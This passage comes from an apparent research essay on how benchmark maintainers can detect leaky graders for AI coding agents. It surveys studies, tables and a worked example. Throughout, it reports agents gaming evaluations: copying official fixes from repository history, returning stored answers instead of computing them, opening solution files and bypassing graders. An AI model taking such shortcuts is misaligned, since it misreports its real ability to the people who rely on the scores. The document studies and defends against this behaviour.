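Honest agents usually meet this kind of requirement on coding tasks. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 72% to 81% of failed runs still identified the files that needed fixing. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at 12 tasks with short solutions that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agent on each task found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. False alarms should therefore be fairly rare if the list is short.

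The list should contain only what every valid solution needs, which may be less than the reference solution reads. A bug in one file sometimes has a good fix in another, so for a coding task the maintainer could require the agent to open at least one of several relevant files. The FixedBench results showed that requiring particular steps was a poor way to grade refusals, but mistakes matter less here. If an honest agent takes an unexpected route, a reviewer spends a few minutes checking the run and the agent keeps its pass.

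The record of what the agent opened also has to be reliable. Searching the saved commands for a database's name will miss a script that opens the database indirectly. A log kept by the database or the file system would catch that access, but it can overstate how much the agent read, since a single search command may open every file in a folder. Whether the agent read the code before or after its first edit matters less. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, an agent built on Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at the very start of every task. Some of its runs may have read the relevant code later, so the test should cover the whole run.

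An agent can pass this test and still use a leak. It might query the orders table, get 21 because of a mistake in the dates, and then copy "23" from a leftover file. To catch this, the maintainer can write a second list of things that no honest solver needs to open, such as the tests, the reference solution and the later version of the code. If an agent passes after opening something on that list, the maintainer has good reason to read the trajectory, though this doesn't prove the agent cheated.

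### Are runs that use an exposed answer shorter?

Researchers measured how the best-documented leak in these studies affected pass rates, but not how it affected run length. Their results therefore don't show whether copying an answer takes less work than finding it, as one would expect.

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder variant of SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. Each task's container holds the code as it was before the fix, but Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers also kept later versions in the repository's history, so an agent could display the official fix with an ordinary command. To measure the effect, they ran the agents both in these containers and in cleaned ones that had the same working files but no later history.

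Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell 6.87 percentage points in the cleaned containers, from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66, while most other commercial models hardly changed. The paper's introduction reports inflation of up to 6.9%, but in its separate results for Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next fell by more, dropping 14.36 points from 57.75% to 43.39%.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the passing runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit, or saved change, that contained the fix. For Opus 4.6, these runs made up 4.67% of all tasks. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound, since the count covers only that one commit and misses agents that found the fix through a general search of the history, a later release or a related change.

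The results give some reason to doubt that these runs were much shorter. Agents often found the fix while exploring the code, so they had already done part of the usual reading. They still had to make the edit, and many would have tested it. Finding the fix probably helped most with working out what to change, which would reduce reasoning tokens more than steps.

Searching for the leak can even make a run longer. In another experiment, the researchers told Qwen models to look at the history before editing anything. The agent had to run two history commands for each file and another for each symbol named in the bug report. With these instructions, the pass rate of Qwen3-Coder Next rose to 64.51%, 21.12 points higher than in the cleaned containers. The instructions both added required steps and increased the use of the leak, so a search for short runs could easily have missed many of these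 passes.

Comparing a model's passing runs on the same task in containers with and without the exposed fix would show how much the leak shortens them. Each model ran five times on every task, so there would often be several runs to compare. The comparison would leave out the tasks where the leak matters most, because a model that passes only with the exposed fix has no passing run without it. For those tasks, the expected length would have to come from stronger agents or a human time estimate.

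A harness could also supply the answer, for example if its developer put an answer key in the model's instructions. An agent with the key wouldn't need to search, so it might save more work than an agent that has to find the fix in the history. But an agent that treats the key as a hint and checks it against the environment could still produce a run of normal length that includes all the required reading. The maintainer would need to inspect the model's full instructions to find this leak, because the agent's actions might look honest.

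### Lucky passes and unusual honest ones

Sahoo and colleagues built a system called AgentLens to study how agents reached their passes. It merges several passing runs on a task into a graph of known ways to solve it. It scores other runs by how much they overlap with the graph and whether reading, editing and testing come in a sensible order. They used it on 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, by agents built on eight models.

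AgentLens classified 122 of the passes (10.7%) as "lucky", meaning that the process was weak, though the fix may still be correct. It used automatic rules to divide these passes into groups.

| Group | Passes | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with no testing | 19 | 3.2 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 12.1 |
| Different but valid approach | 15 | 15.5 |
| Repeated trial and error | 42 | 35.6 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 |

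Only the top row, which has 19 passes, was limited to runs of eight steps or fewer. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of those passes, including all six lucky passes on one task. This looks more like one model's tendency to skip tests than a series of leaks. A fixed limit of eight steps would mostly have flagged that model's runs, which is another reason to estimate each agent's speed.

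The 41 incomplete fixes are closer to what a maintainer of a leaky grader would look for. According to Sahoo and colleagues, these runs passed because the tests did not cover the missing part of the fix. They averaged about 12 steps, which is not especially short. But the classification relied on low overlap with other solutions, which a correct but unusual fix can also have. Stricter tests on the final code would show how many of these passes were false.

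An unusually short run can be legitimate. On a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, Opus 4.6 passed in eight steps. It spent six steps finding and reading the relevant code and two making edits that made the program stop early when a setting was zero. The reference solution changed other parts of the code. Sahoo and colleagues judged the fix valid, although the agent ran no tests. A step limit would have flagged this run, but the required-reading test would probably have cleared it immediately.

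Roughly 53% of passing runs were coherent but did not closely follow the usual solutions, so distance from other runs is weak evidence of a leak. The "valid" label for the 15 lucky passes should also be treated with some caution, because the rules gave that label to any run that did not fit another group.

AgentLens treats other passing runs as examples of good work, so it has the same weakness as an expected length calculated from the benchmark's own runs. If most of the passing runs used a leak, the leak would become part of the graph, and an agent that solved the task honestly could score lower than one that used the leak.

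The most suspicious passes in the study included both short and longer runs. On a task from requests, a Python library for contacting websites, GPT-5.3-Codex passed in six steps. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the library's code. GPT-4.1 passed the same task after 34 steps of reading and searching, also without an edit. If the records are complete, both agents passed without fixing the bug, much like a do-nothing run.

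Unreliable tests could explain this. Gupta and colleagues report that some SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same library fail intermittently because their tests contact outside websites that don't always respond. If a required test originally failed for that reason, it could later pass on unchanged code. Comparing the final source code with the original would have flagged both runs, while a check on run length might have found only the six-step one.

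## How can a genuinely easy task be told from a leaky one?

When a weak agent passes a hard task, or a run looks too short, the usual innocent explanation is that the task is easy. The ten best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators had estimated how long each fix would take. Liu and colleagues found that the annotators put 49% of the 285 tasks under 15 minutes and none over four hours. Of the 51 tasks that all ten agents fail, the annotators put 14% under 15 minutes and 33% over an hour.

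This is good evidence that the agents share so many successes because the tasks are easy. Memorised fixes don't seem to explain it, since the agents did no better on older tasks (correlation −0.07, not clearly different from zero). But we can learn little about the graders from the time estimates. An annotator who estimated ten minutes for a fix was judging the intended work, not whether the tests would catch a bad fix, so any of the 140 or so quick tasks could have lax tests as well as an easy solution.

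Easy tasks are also common in larger collections. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 coding tasks that an agent built on one open model had attempted about five times each. The agent passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks and at least one attempt on 67.5%, so flagging every task it ever passed would flag nearly 31,000.

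A model could predict the agent's success fairly well (AUC 0.863) from the reference fix, the codebase and the wording of the issue. The best predictors were how scattered the fix was and how large the codebase was. A maintainer can therefore check with little effort whether a suspicious task looks easy from these features. But the model was trained on the graders' verdicts, so if some type of task is usually leaky, it will learn to treat that type as easy.

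### Why the standard for "weak" ages

An agent that was weak last year may have a much stronger successor at the same price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at 47% a quarter, so even a choice of weak agent made six months ago may need checking.

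These figures come from mathematics, science and games, and agent tasks may follow a different trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall per year for a group of benchmarks that included software engineering.

Small models score almost as well as the best models on some tests but not on others. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and 96.3% for the best model. Scores on agent tasks can be far lower. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* passed 19.5% of its runs. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters as an agent in simulated houses, and it reached none of its 200 targets. A small model's score on exam questions is therefore a poor basis for judging whether its pass on an agent task is surprising.

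Simple harnesses also perform better now because the models they run have improved. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol in a basic open-source harness, and it passed 80.5% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. The best leaderboard entry from 2023 to 2025 solved 79.2%.

An old model with public weights, run in an unchanged harness, can serve as a steady standard, whereas the ability of "the cheapest current model" changes over time.

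### Difficulty labels that are wrong

Human difficulty labels can be wrong in either direction. Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, so a "hard" label on such a task will cause false alarms. People find interactive terminal programs straightforward, but agents can get completely stuck in them. GPT-5 sometimes opened the text editor nano and then could not use it. If a weak agent passes such a task, an "easy" label may stop anyone from noticing that the pass is odd.

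Of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved, annotators estimated that about seven would take under 15 minutes. Those seven or so might be harder than they look, or their graders might reject good fixes.

Difficulty labels also go out of date. According to Bercovich, many tasks that seemed reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2 would be too easy now. The rules for version 3 generally exclude any task an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days.

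A label can make a leak seem more or less likely, but it can't show whether a particular task has one. The following four tests provide more direct evidence.

### Withhold something the task needs

For this test, the maintainer copies the environment, removes information that the task depends on, and reruns the weak agent several times on the copy. On an easy task with a sound grader, the pass rate should fall to the rate for guessing. If the agent still passes more often than that, it didn't need the information, and the task is probably leaky.

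The method comes from research on language datasets. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right on 67% of SNLI, a standard dataset, where always choosing the most common answer would score 34%. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets and clearly beat the most common answer on six. Researchers call this kind of test a partial-input baseline.

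*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested models given only the question on a task where agents explore a simulated house and answer questions about it. These models matched or beat the best agents, except when the agent started very close to the object the question was about.

Garg and colleagues found a similar problem in their benchmark of 800 multiple-choice questions. The agent that never reached a target still answered 45.5% correctly, almost the same as the 45.4% the same model scored with no images. Random guessing scored 33.0%. With images from the correct route, the model scored 57.4%, so those images contained useful information that the agent had not collected.

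A high score without the necessary information doesn't prove that agents ignore it when they have it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the first sentence of some examples so that the correct answer changed. A model that saw only the second sentence was bound to get these wrong, but models that saw both sentences mostly got them right. If an agent still passes a task after the information is removed, the task has a fault, but other runs on it may still have been honest.

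A low score does not prove that a task is sound either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with an artificial dataset in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They replaced the first sentence of each example with the correct answer and made sure that the second sentence alone gave no clue. A model that saw only the second sentence could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could score 100% without understanding either. They also found milder cases in SNLI itself, where adding only the last noun of the first sentence let their model solve 15% of the examples it had failed with the second sentence alone.

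The same thing happened in the house benchmark. On questions about how many rooms the route had visited, the model scored only 28.4% without images, so these questions looked sound. But in the conditions that supplied images from the correct route, the number of images equalled the number of rooms in 69 of 116 questions, so a model could score 59.5% by counting the images and ignoring their content. The test without images missed this leak because it left no images to count.

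The maintainer must also make sure that the information is gone. *Kepler* (2026) describes an experiment on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, meant to measure how much a set of tools helped an agent. The developers left the tools out of the control group's workspace, but the tools were still on the disk. All six control agents found and used them, and the developers withdrew their conclusion.

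Before withholding information from an agent, it helps to check that the agent used it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so withholding the tool would have changed nothing.

### Change the data and rerun the work

If an agent submits a program, the maintainer can run it on a new problem of the same kind. The program should give the new answer if it does the intended work, but the old one if it returns a stored or copied answer.

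*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) applies this test to programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves. Partial differential equations describe how a quantity changes across space and time, and most have no simple exact solution. To get an exact answer for grading, task writers often choose the solution first and derive the equation's inputs from it. The agent can then recover the solution from those inputs.

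An agent built on GPT-5.2 attempted 290 tasks five times each and passed 1,162 of the 1,450 runs. In 125 of those passes, about one in ten, the program returned the known solution instead of a computed one. Five of these programs ran a solver but returned the known solution anyway. The shortcut accounted for 35% of the passes on wave equations and none of those on elasticity, so it distorted which equations looked easy.

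The researchers then repeated all the runs with a prompt that forbade the shortcut. Of the 125 runs that had used it, 107 now passed by solving the equation. Most of these tasks were both leaky and within the agent's ability, so checking only whether the agent could do the work would have missed the leak.

The 125 programs were easy to find because their answers matched the exact solution to within rounding error, while real solvers made larger errors. Linghu and Wang used the rerun test only on 90 programs, from this and later experiments, that were too tangled to trace. They changed only the lines that defined the problem and compared the output with the solution to the changed problem. The full procedure had correctly classified all 45 programs on which they had tested it.

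None of the 90 programs returned a known solution, but 28 failed on the new problem because they relied on a special feature of the original equation. For example, 13 assumed that one part of the answer was always half the other. When the researchers used new data that kept the special feature, the 28 programs worked again. Without this second run, the researchers would have wrongly counted them as leaks. If the instruction asks for a general program, however, programs this narrow should fail anyway.

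The opposite mistake is to change the data too little. Linghu and Wang wrote programs that only scaled and shifted stored answers. These passed all 96 reruns with a stronger source, a different boundary value or a finer grid, but failed all 64 that changed the structure of the problem.

This test needs something that can be run again, which is one reason to prefer, as Bercovich does, tasks that ask for software instead of an answer. For a task like the shop example, the maintainer could replay the agent's saved commands on a different database. If those commands include numbers the agent read off the screen, the whole agent has to run again.

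### Apply stricter tests to the agent's output

Someone other than the original test author can write new tests from the instruction and run them on the weak agent's work. The work should pass if the task is merely easy, and fail at least one new test if the grader accepted a wrong outcome.

Yao and colleagues automated this in a system called TestJack. A language model makes three copies of the codebase, one with the agent's changes, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It lists the requirements in the instruction, looks for any that the official tests miss, and writes a test for each fault it suspects. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the agent's work fails it. A second model then rejects any test that requires more than the instruction does.

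TestJack refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing runs by leading models on five coding benchmarks, which lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Share refuted | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
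| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the passes, and the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, more than nine in ten passes were not refuted, so most were legitimate even by a stricter standard. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon use tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, yet they had the highest shares of refuted passes. Their tasks are also larger, which leaves more requirements for a test author to miss.

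In one refuted run, the agent had to change how a library website moves readers' notes between books when some notes conflict. The code should have counted the conflicts, but the agent's version always reported one. It also cancelled the whole move, including notes that could have moved safely. The official test contained a single conflict and no other notes, so neither error could make it fail.

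Stricter tests can reject honest work when the instruction is unclear. Yao and colleagues found unclear instructions in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. One task asked for a monitoring system that declares a service recovered after two successful checks. All seven passing runs reported a count of two at that moment, while the reference solution had already reset the count to zero. The instruction allowed either count. TestJack attributes the fault to the instruction if the instruction never states the requirement and most of the models with passing runs skip that requirement. The rule is sensible, but it can excuse a mistake that most models make.

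The new tests work best if the person or model writing them has seen the agent's output. A method that wrote extra tests in advance caught only 9.9% of the failures that the full TestJack audit found on three of the benchmarks. The reported costs imply about $9 per audited pass, which is affordable for a short list of suspicious passes.

### Read the run for the step that did the work

A reader can trace the run back from what the grader checked to the step that produced it, and then to the information that step used. On an easy task, the agent did a short piece of real work with the data the author meant it to use. On a leaky one, the agent used a leftover answer or guessed, or no step produced the result, as in the two runs that passed a requests task without editing the library.

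Looking for suspicious behaviour is less useful because, as Shao and colleagues observed, many shortcuts consist of ordinary actions such as searching a codebase, reading a file or saving a result for later. A file search is fine if it finds the bug but not if it finds the answer, so anyone reviewing a run has to know which information the task was supposed to require.

Reading works well when the run is clear. Two experts in the differential equation study agreed on 96% of their labels for 250 passing programs. But on the 90 tangled programs, they both rejected 42 and disagreed about 47 of the other 48. In the rerun test, all 42 turned out to have calculated their answers. When a program is hard to follow, running it on new data is better than asking another reader.

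### One task through all four tests

Suppose a task supplies a 400,000-line server log and asks for a script that lists every IP address with more than 100 failed logins in any ten-minute period. The task's author estimates six hours of human work and labels the task hard. The grader runs the script on the same log and checks for the seven correct addresses. A small agent passes all five of its runs, each in a few minutes.

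The maintainer first replaces every timestamp in the log with the same value. The log also contains misconfigured machines whose logins fail at a slow rate all day, so the total number of failures doesn't reveal the answer. The agent still passes three of five new runs, but only because it finds a backup of the original log. After the maintainer deletes the backup, it passes none. The agent evidently needs the timestamps, so it is unlikely to be copying the answer from a leftover list of addresses.

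Next, the maintainer runs the five original scripts on a new log with different attackers. Four give the right list. The fifth prints nothing because it only handles dates from 2025 and the new log is from 2026, but it works on another new log from 2025. All five scripts therefore calculate their answers from the log.

For a stricter test, the maintainer adds an address with 60 failures at 10:08 and 60 more at 10:12. The reference solution finds it, but two of the five scripts do not. They count failures from 10:00 to 10:10 and from 10:10 to 10:20, so neither count exceeds 60. These scripts are wrong because the instruction covers "any ten-minute period". The maintainer also considers requiring alphabetical order but drops the idea because it isn't in the instruction.

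In the two failing runs, the agent appears to have attempted the task honestly. It read a few lines of the log, wrote a loop to count failures and printed the result. It had solved a slightly simpler problem, which gave the right answer on the original log because no attack there crossed a ten-minute boundary.

The task is both easy and under-tested. Three of the five scripts meet the stricter standard, so the "hard" label is wrong for agents and would keep causing false alarms if left uncorrected. The other two were false passes, so the grader also needs the extra address.

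Other results would have led to other verdicts:

| With the times removed | On the new log | Extra address | How the script gets its list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Correct list | Found | Counts over every ten-minute period | Easy, with no leak found |
| Fails | Correct list | Missed | Counts in fixed ten-minute blocks | Easy and under-tested |
| Passes | Old list | Missed | Prints a list that the agent found in a leftover file | Leaky, with an exposed answer |
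| Fails | Old list | Missed | Prints a list that the agent worked out from the original log | Leaky, because the grader accepts a fixed list |

In the bottom row, the agent analysed the log correctly but did not write the script the task asked for. Running the script on a new log would reveal this, but withholding the times would not, because the agent needed them to work out the list.

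## Which leaks do weak agents and short runs fail to reveal?

All four tests start from a suspicious pass, and most tasks never produce one. Those tasks may still have leaks, because a leak shows up only if an agent finds it, uses it and passes.

In the earlier benchmark, 100 of 1,000 hard tasks are leaky and a small model passes 5% of the sound ones. Suppose half of the leaks are shallow, and the small model passes those tasks 60% of the time. The other half are deep, and the small model never finds them, so it passes those tasks 5% of the time, just like sound ones. The table shows how likely each kind of leak is on a given task.

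| | Before any runs | After one small model fails | After five independent small models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow leak | 5% | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| Deep leak | 5% | 5.1% | 5.3% |

Five failures by small models nearly rule out a shallow leak but slightly raise the chance of a deep one, because they eliminate other possibilities. Running more small models doesn't help detect deep leaks. It also helps less with shallow leaks than the table suggests, because real models tend to fail the same tasks.

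### How often agents miss a leak that is there

Nobody knows how many leaks an ordinary benchmark contains, so the number that agents miss is also unknown. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting leaks in text games such as Wordle and Sudoku. In one setting, the solution was in a file the agent could open, and software recorded whether the agent read it.

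Twelve models played sets of three consecutive games and opened the solution file in an average of 12.7% of the sets. At that rate, five independent sets would all miss the leak about half the time. The rate ranged from 56% for Grok 4.1 Fast to zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.4 mini won only 34% of these games, so it had a lot to gain from the file. A maintainer who had picked it as the weak agent would have seen no sign of this leak.

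Testing with a model known to take shortcuts can also leave leaks undetected, because such models often find one kind of leak and miss another. GPT-5.4 mini exploited planted bugs in the games' code in 40% of its sets. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in only 10% of its sets, but in two-player games it read its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

Most models used the planted leaks more often as the games got harder. They used them less often, but still sometimes, when the prompt forbade it. A benchmark that tells agents not to take shortcuts will probably have fewer false passes, but its maintainer will also get fewer warnings of a leak. When Roth and colleagues let models remember up to ten games of Wordle, the ones that found the solution file often needed several games to do so. Most benchmarks start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so their agents don't get that chance.

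These rates come from games with leaks that the researchers designed, and an agent that opens a file may only be exploring. The 87% shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks, but it shows that several capable models can overlook an answer in a readable file.

### Work that is almost right

Some leaks help only an agent that has already done most of the task. Zhang and colleagues looked for these with near-misses, which are versions of the reference solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. They tested 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 33 of them, the grader correctly failed a do-nothing run but passed at least one near-miss. On average, it failed only 53% of the near-misses on those tasks.

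On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the graders gave full marks to a reference fix with one block of changes removed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a run that did nothing failed all 33 usable tasks, but the graders for six of them accepted output that a manual review found defective.

A small model that can't find the customer's booking will never get as far as making all but one of the required changes, so its failure doesn't show whether the grader would pass a run with one change missing. Run length doesn't help either, because if an honest run takes 20 steps, leaving one out makes it only 5% shorter.

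Weak agents can still be better than strong ones at exposing some incomplete tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well coding agents do on visible tests and on held-out ones. The gap between the scores grew with program size but shrank as models became more capable. *SpecBench* attributes the effect of size to interactions between parts of a program, which multiply faster than tests of individual features. A weaker model may get each feature to pass its own test but fail to make the features work together. So a weak agent is useful if the grader accepts the kind of wrong work that weak agents produce, and much less useful if the grader accepts wrong work only when it is nearly right.

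### What a reviewer finds after the control runs

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems get past the reference and do-nothing controls. The researchers had a language model turn existing benchmark tasks into new ones. Each new task first had to pass both controls. A second model with read-only access then checked the instruction and the grader for shortcuts, missing requirements and exposed solutions. If a task failed the controls or this review, the first model could try again, for up to five rounds.

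Over 1,451 rounds, the controls rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected another 638, or 58% of the 1,102 that had passed the controls. It most often found that the grader rewarded a shortcut, in 565 rounds. The controls could not have caught this flaw because neither control attempts a shortcut. In 323 rounds the grader did not evaluate the requested outcome, and in 51 the environment leaked the solution.

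The 58% figure does not measure how many published tasks have hidden faults, because a model wrote these tasks and one bad task could count in several rounds. The reviewer also objected to faults that made agents lose credit, such as a requirement missing from the instruction (255 rounds).

The reviewer may also have raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had a model read the graders for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The model reported 723 suspected defects, and only 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. This filter was strict, since any doubt counted as a refutation. If the same share of the 565 shortcut findings held up, both controls would still have missed a shortcut in about 120 rounds.

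### Leaks that one generation of models uses and another doesn't

Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A program first marked possible signs of a shortcut, such as a command that read a codebase's history or contacted an outside website. A language model then judged every run, marked or not. A second model argued for the opposite verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

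To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation (an unearned pass with evidence of deliberate exploitation). They agreed on 31 runs, or 34 when the only question was whether the agent had earned the pass. The automatic verdicts matched all 31 labels on which the researchers agreed. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the eight runs on which they disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. Even for clear cases, 31 correct verdicts out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of around 10%.

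The largest differences between models were on SWE-Bench Pro. For each developer, the table covers tasks that both earlier models passed, and the newest model's row includes only those it also passed. A task counts as a violation if any of its passing runs was a violation.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15% to 38% |
| Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60% to 84% |
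| Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 0.5% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59% to 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

An audit of only the earlier models would have missed most of these leaks. Opus 4.7 had violations on 11 of the 36 tasks where Fable 5 did, and GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on just one of the 71 tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 tasks, so no statistic that uses only passes and failures, such as the item-rest correlation, could distinguish the two models on these tasks.

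An audit of only the newest models could also miss the leaks. GPT-6 Astra had no violations, but the upper limit of 4% applies to its own behaviour, not to the share of tasks that are leaky. If the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol used were still within reach, a maintainer who looked only at GPT-6 Astra's runs would not see them, and the next model might use them again.

However, they may not have been accessible. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to code history or the internet across the models, so a change in configuration could explain some or all of the fall. For this reason, they don't attribute the fall to better alignment. The same problem affects the earlier rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5. Opus 4.7 also had more chances to commit a violation, because it had three attempts at each task while each Fable model had one. With equal attempts, the rise might have been even larger.

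The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks in the comparison, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. These failures explain little of the drop in the violation rate, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. But such failures can also hide a leak, because a leaky task looks hard when a model doesn't use the exposed answer and can't do the work itself.

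GPT-5.1 Codex did reveal a different problem, with 29 unearned passes that did not count as violations. GPT-5.6 Sol had two and GPT-6 Astra had four. Such passes include incomplete or mistaken work that the grader accepted, so the result fits the pattern in *SpecBench*, where weaker models benefited more from incomplete tests. But this is only one model, and Opus 4.7 had no such passes on this benchmark.

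### Leaky tasks that no ordinary agent passes

A task can have a leak even if every agent that attempts it honestly fails. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found four such tasks among the 125 in Terminal-Bench 3 that no ordinary agent had passed. The benchmark's record includes 4,668 runs in which the agent was prompted to pass by any available route. The auditors counted a bypass only if the agent had left behind something that defeated the grader's check, not if it had only gained access to the grader's files, and they required evidence of this besides the score.

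None of the signals in the earlier sections could have identified these four tasks, since each signal needs at least one pass by an ordinary agent. In ordinary agents' results, the four looked the same as the 78 tasks that the auditors kept as credible unsolved problems. If a later model bypassed one of the four graders, a leaderboard would show it as the first to solve that task.

The count of four tasks with a bypass is probably too low. The auditors looked for broken reference solutions and infrastructure failures first and gave each task only the first label that fitted, so some tasks in those groups may also have had a bypass. The audit's totals imply that only one of the four tasks had a recorded pass by its reference solution, which leaves no record that the graders for the other three would accept the intended work.

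Deliberate adversarial audits can find faults that weak agents and short runs miss. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 219 flaws found this way in ten popular benchmarks.

### Shortcuts that come after hours of work

An agent has often done much of the usual work before it uses a leak, so its run can be of normal length. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied 314 runs in which human reviewers had identified attempts to gain credit without doing the intended task. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success came at 76%, usually after legitimate work.

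Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose honest passes typically take 40,000 tokens, works honestly for 18,000 tokens, then turns to a shortcut and finishes at 30,000. With the same spread, the run's z-score is about −0.6, which is within the normal range. The agent has probably also opened the files that any solver must read, so the required-reading test may not flag the run either. Checking the run against a list of things that no honest solver needs to open would be more likely to catch the shortcut.

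The 314 runs are not a random sample. In some, researchers had encouraged the agent to look for shortcuts, and an agent without that encouragement might turn to a shortcut earlier or later.

Long tasks give agents more time to look for a leak. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take hours, includes several attempted shortcuts that took 30 to 40 steps or more. But the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. With the spread from the earlier example, a cut-off of −2 flags runs shorter than about 37% of the expected length, which covers most of that range. None of the attempts earned a pass, so a shortcut that worked might have taken longer.

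## How should a benchmark maintainer act on these signals?

No set of checks will find every leak, but the easiest checks here are also the most conclusive. A maintainer who runs them first can remove the clearest leaks before paying for model runs or reading trajectories.

| Step | What to record | When to flag | What a flag justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and do-nothing runs on every task | Both verdicts, each from a fresh environment | The reference solution fails, or the do-nothing run passes | Leaving the task out of scores until someone explains the result |
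| Trivial policies on every task | The policy, its output and the verdict | Any policy passes | Inspecting the grader, and repairing the task unless the output was correct |
| Small-model runs | The verdict of every run, and the pass rate expected beforehand | The model passes a task it should almost always fail | Reading the passing run |
| Length of passing runs | Output tokens, how the run ended and what the agent opened | The run is far too short for that task and agent, or skips required reading | Reading that run before the others |
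| Human reading | The step that produced the pass, and the reader's verdict | The agent did not do the intended work | Repairing, removing or labelling the task |

Rerunning a grader usually takes few resources, and Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, expects hundreds of repeats to show no failures. A grader that gives different verdicts on identical work needs fixing before the maintainer can learn much from the later steps.

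The maintainer should write down the expected pass rate before the small model runs, so that its passes can't influence the estimate. A surprising pass or a short run is a reason to read the trajectory, but not to change a score.

Small models also help with the length check. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks and found that the weaker ones used more tokens at every level of difficulty. On the easiest tasks, the three strongest models used 42% as many tokens as the rest. If a small model passes a task in fewer tokens than the strong models, both the pass and the short run are unusual, so that run should be among the first the maintainer reads.

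The record should also include how each run ended, because the length of a run that hits the time limit partly reflects that limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs that hit the limit still passed.

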